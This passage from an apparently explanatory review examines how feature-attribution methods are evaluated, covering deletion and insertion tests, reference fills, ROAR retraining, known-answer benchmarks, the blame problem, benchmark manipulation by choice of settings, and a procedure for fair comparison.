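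Generative fills are more realistic, but they can restore the removed evidence. In an example from Picard and colleagues, a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, and the generative model paints new snow where the test removed it. They conclude that the fill shouldn't depend on the image.

To fix this, they create a separate reference image for each network. They search for an image that brings the activity just before the last layer close to zero, while keeping the strength of each spatial frequency at the average for natural images. This gave a better balance between removing information and staying close to the training data.

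The remedy requires access to the network's internals, and the search may not find the best image. The search looks for an image that produces almost no activity, which partly guarantees low class scores. The better balance makes the reference more credible, but it doesn't prove that the resulting ranking of methods is correct. A mixture of a photograph and the reference image could still produce activity that neither produces alone.

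### Added noise in a linear model

Picard and colleagues also derive the best deletion order for linear models. With a reference of zero, the best order ranks features by weight times value. Occlusion, RISE, integrated gradients and gradient × input all give this order. In the example above, these products are 5 and 3, so x₁ is deleted first.

Their second result concerns a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. They claim that the best order sorts features by weight, largest first, as plain gradients do, but the order should be reversed. The noise averages ½, so adding it raises the output by half the feature's weight on average. Starting with the largest weight therefore gives the largest area, which is the worst deletion score. For f = x₁ + 3x₂ at (5, 1), deleting x₂ first gives average outputs of 8, 9.5 and 10 and an area of 18.5, while deleting x₁ first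 gives an area of 17.5.

The claim would be true if the noise had a negative average, but all orders tie if it averages zero. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments on images, and the two fixed references above still show that the best order for a linear model depends on the reference.

### Combining deletion and insertion

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tried to make rankings consistent across fills. As Picard and colleagues describe their work, the ranking of six methods varied with the fill, so they proposed a combined measure:

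combined score = insertion area − deletion area

If both tests use the same reference, a random order scores 0 on this measure on average, because both tests then run the model on random sets of every size. A positive score is therefore better than chance.

The combined score still depends on the reference. In the two-feature example with the reference (0, 0), putting x₁ first gives an insertion area of 9 and a deletion area of 7, for a score of 2, while putting x₂ first gives −2. With the reference (4, 0), the two scores swap.

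Blücher and colleagues found more consistent rankings with the combined measure in their experiments. But Picard and colleagues tested 12 methods with 10 fills and found it as unstable as the separate tests. They suggest that the earlier study lacked fills that remove a lot of information. Rankings that are consistent across fills that remove little information may therefore not hold for fills that remove more.

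### Retraining after each removal

Another way to avoid off-distribution inputs is to retrain the model on data with the features removed. The best-known test of this kind is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). ROAR replaces each image's top-ranked pixels in both the training and test data, trains a new network and measures its accuracy. It repeats this with larger shares of pixels. The new network was trained on images with these replacements, so a drop in accuracy is better evidence that the removed pixels contained useful information.

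The paper trains five networks for every combination of method and share of pixels, because training results vary. Training so many networks soon becomes impractical. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) trained three networks for each of eight methods at five shares, 120 in total, and had to use a collection of small images instead of ImageNet.

A larger problem is that ROAR never tests the model being explained. Suppose the label is 2X₁ but the model is f = X₁ + 3X₂, where X₂ is independent of X₁. A faithful output-based explanation ranks X₂ first. After ROAR removes X₂, a retrained model can still predict perfectly from X₁, so the explanation scores badly. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly observes that ROAR shows more about whether a method finds the dataset's key features than about a particular model. Redundant features also make the results harder to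 interpret, because accuracy may not fall until ROAR has removed every copy of the same information.

The fill can still distort the score after retraining. If an explanation highlights a dog's outline, filling those pixels with one colour leaves a dog-shaped patch that the new network can learn to recognise. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR and a related test, ROAD, persistently give blurry maps better scores.

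Katakam (2026) applied ROAR to tabular data in *AGOP-IxG*. He averaged each method's local scores into one ranking of the columns, replaced the top 5% to 50% of columns with their training averages, and retrained the model. On census income data, the areas under the accuracy curves for five methods ranged from 0.3940 to 0.4005 (lower is better). The original accuracy was 81.5%, so the area would be about 0.408 if removing columns had no effect. Even the best ranking lowered the average accuracy by less than three percentage points.

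Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features. Scoring a random ranking would help check this, because if it also scored about 0.40, the test couldn't distinguish a good ranking from a bad one on these data.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers can build a model whose behaviour they know instead of removing features from one they don't understand. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs small handwritten neural networks with artificial data. One network computes a weighted sum, another contains features that cancel each other, and a third changes a number's weight according to a category. Researchers can then compare an explanation method's scores with the true ones.

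These tests can find software faults. In one task, the popular library Captum gave large scores to irrelevant features when it ran DeepLIFT, a method that uses a network's internals. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to a normalisation step that the library applied when it should not have. Correcting this reduced the error from 62.9 to 0.

But the true scores also depend on a reference. In most of the tasks with exact scores, Lee and colleagues set a feature to 0 and record the change in output. A feature already at 0 therefore has a true score of 0, even though they say a good method should give a non-zero score to a meaningful zero, such as a heart rate of 0. In their logical tasks, every feature is +1 for true or −1 for false, so 0 isn't a possible value. Instead, the reference is an input with every feature false when the output is true, and one with every feature true when the output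 is false.

The true scores also depend on how the test divides an interaction's effect between the inputs. Suppose a number x has a weight of 1 if a category c is 0, and a weight of 3 if c is 1. At x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 6. XAI-Units first sets x to 0, which lowers the output by 6, and then sets c to 0, which changes nothing, so the true scores are 6 for x and 0 for c. With the same reference, the Shapley values are 4 and 2, so this test would count a correct Shapley calculation as an error. On the hand-built networks for this kind of interaction, integrated gradients had an average error of 0 and a method that samples Shapley values had an error of 0.073, at least part of which comes from how the test defines the true scores.

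A test needs fewer assumptions if it specifies only which features matter. Lee and colleagues trained a language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They measured how much credit each method gave that word compared with the rest of the prompt. For the version of the model that responded most reliably, leave-one-out deletion scored 1.00, Shapley sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37 and KernelSHAP 0.14. This task suits leave-one-out scores because a single word determines the response and nothing else can replace it.

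### The blame problem

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) describes how hard it is to tell whether a poor test score is due to the explanation or the model. In its example, LIME correctly highlights the body of a bird, but the classifier still predicts a bird after the test hides the body. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that LIME failed.

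Known-answer tests have the same problem when the model is trained rather than built by hand, because it may not learn the rule that produced the data. Katakam derives the true scores for his artificial tasks from that rule rather than from the trained network. He leaves out the cases the network gets wrong, but a network can predict correctly without following the rule.

His tasks also define the true score as the slope of the rule times the feature's distance from the training average. His method multiplies a filtered version of the network's slope by the same distance. SHAP isn't designed to reproduce this product for nonlinear models. On the task with interactions, his method had a rank correlation of 0.534 with the true scores, compared with 0.466 for SHAP. Unfiltered gradient × input scored 0.431, so the shared formula isn't the only reason for the difference.

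Akhavan Rahnama argues that only true scores taken from an interpretable model avoid the blame problem. In logistic regression, for example, the log-odds are a sum of terms, so each feature's weight times its value can serve as its true score. But these products are still measured from a reference value of 0, so a correct explanation that uses a different reference value could fail the test. He acknowledges that success on simple models doesn't guarantee success on black boxes.

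Tests that compare explanations with human annotations can give a method a low score because the model behaves oddly, even when the explanations are accurate. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, changed a linear digit classifier so that the top left pixel added the same large amount to the score of every digit. The predictions stayed the same, and the explanation, each pixel's weight times its value, still described the model exactly. But the share of images whose highest-scoring pixel lay inside a box around the digit fell from 100% to 0%.

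The altered inputs can also distort a test's results. In a pixel-flipping test, Wang and Wang found that masking pixels in a random order lowered a network's accuracy faster than masking them in the order given by Grad-CAM, a method that uses the network's gradients. One likely reason is that random masking damages the whole image, while Grad-CAM tends to select compact areas. Masking patches of the same size in both orders would reduce this difference.

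### Choosing settings that favour one method

The researcher also has to choose how many pixels to remove at each step and how to process the scores. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, showed how someone could use these choices to make a preferred method win. They compared KernelSHAP with gradient-based saliency maps and LRP, which passes the output back through the network's layers. The table shows the methods' areas for handwritten digits. Lower areas are better.

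| Method | Uniform noise as the fill | Blur as the fill |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Changing the fill from noise to blur moves LRP from last place to first. Both fills are common, so a reader who saw only one column would have no reason to suspect a problem.

For each dataset, Wickstrøm and colleagues considered three fills and three step sizes, with and without normalising the scores, which gives 18 combinations. On PneumoniaMNIST, they could make any of the three methods win by choosing the combination. This isn't surprising, because if three methods were equally good and the winner under each combination were independently random, any given method would have a more than 99.9% chance of winning at least once. Real results aren't independent across combinations, but the calculation shows why a win under one chosen setting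 is weak evidence.

One proposal is to rank the methods under every combination of settings and average the ranks, which is more complete than reporting a few selected results. On ImageNet, saliency ranked first under the standard settings and under all three settings chosen to favour a particular method, but it had the worst average rank across all combinations.

The average still depends on which combinations the researcher includes. Adding several kinds of blur, for example, would favor methods that do well with blur. The average can also hide a consistent pattern, such as one method ranking first with every noise fill and another with every blur. Readers need the separate rankings to see this.

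### Scoring loss-based methods by loss

The ordinary deletion test measures the output, so it is unsuitable for explanations of the error. If we add a feature X₃ that the model ignores to the earlier example of the faulty model f = 2X₁ + X₂ with the label 2X₁, SAGE ranks the features X₁, X₃, X₂, with the harmful X₂ last, while an output-based method such as Shapley effects ranks them X₁, X₂, X₃.

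The table compares the two orders. Averaging the output over a feature's values removes that feature. Both tests use mean squared error over the data, one against the label and the other against the model's original output. Removing important features should raise this error, so a larger area is better.

| Deletion order | Area for error against the label | Area for change in the output |
|---|---|---|
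| X₁, X₃, X₂ (loss-based) | 12.5 | 10.5 |
| X₁, X₂, X₃ (output-based) | 11.5 | 11.5 |

Each feature ranking scores best on the test that measures the behaviour it describes. A researcher who tested SAGE only on changes in the output would wrongly conclude that it had ranked X₂ incorrectly.

### A procedure for a fair test

A researcher can reduce these problems with the following procedure:

1. Decide what to test before looking at any results. Write down whether the explanations concern the output or the loss, which class and scale they use, and whether the question is about a fixed model or about the data. Use retraining only for questions about the data.
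2. Fix several references in advance. Include one that suits the question, the references that the competing methods use, and at least one that none of them uses. For images, include both mild and harsh fills.
3. Where a method lets the user choose its reference, run it with each of the test's references. This shows whether it wins only when the two match.
4. Check each reference by running the model on an input made entirely of reference values. Report any confident prediction, and measure how far the partly altered inputs are from the training data.
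5. Use the same features and step size for every method. Testing five methods on 1,000 images with four references takes about 3.9 million model runs if the test removes 196 patches one at a time, but only 300,000 if it removes 14 at a time.
6. Include random orders as control explanations. If a method doesn't beat them, check whether the explanation, the model or the altered inputs could be responsible.
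7. Score loss-based methods by the change in loss on test data, and output-based methods by the change in output.
8. Report the ranking for every reference and setting, with the uncertainty across inputs. An average rank can accompany these results but shouldn't replace them. If the winner changes with the reference, name the references under which each method wins.
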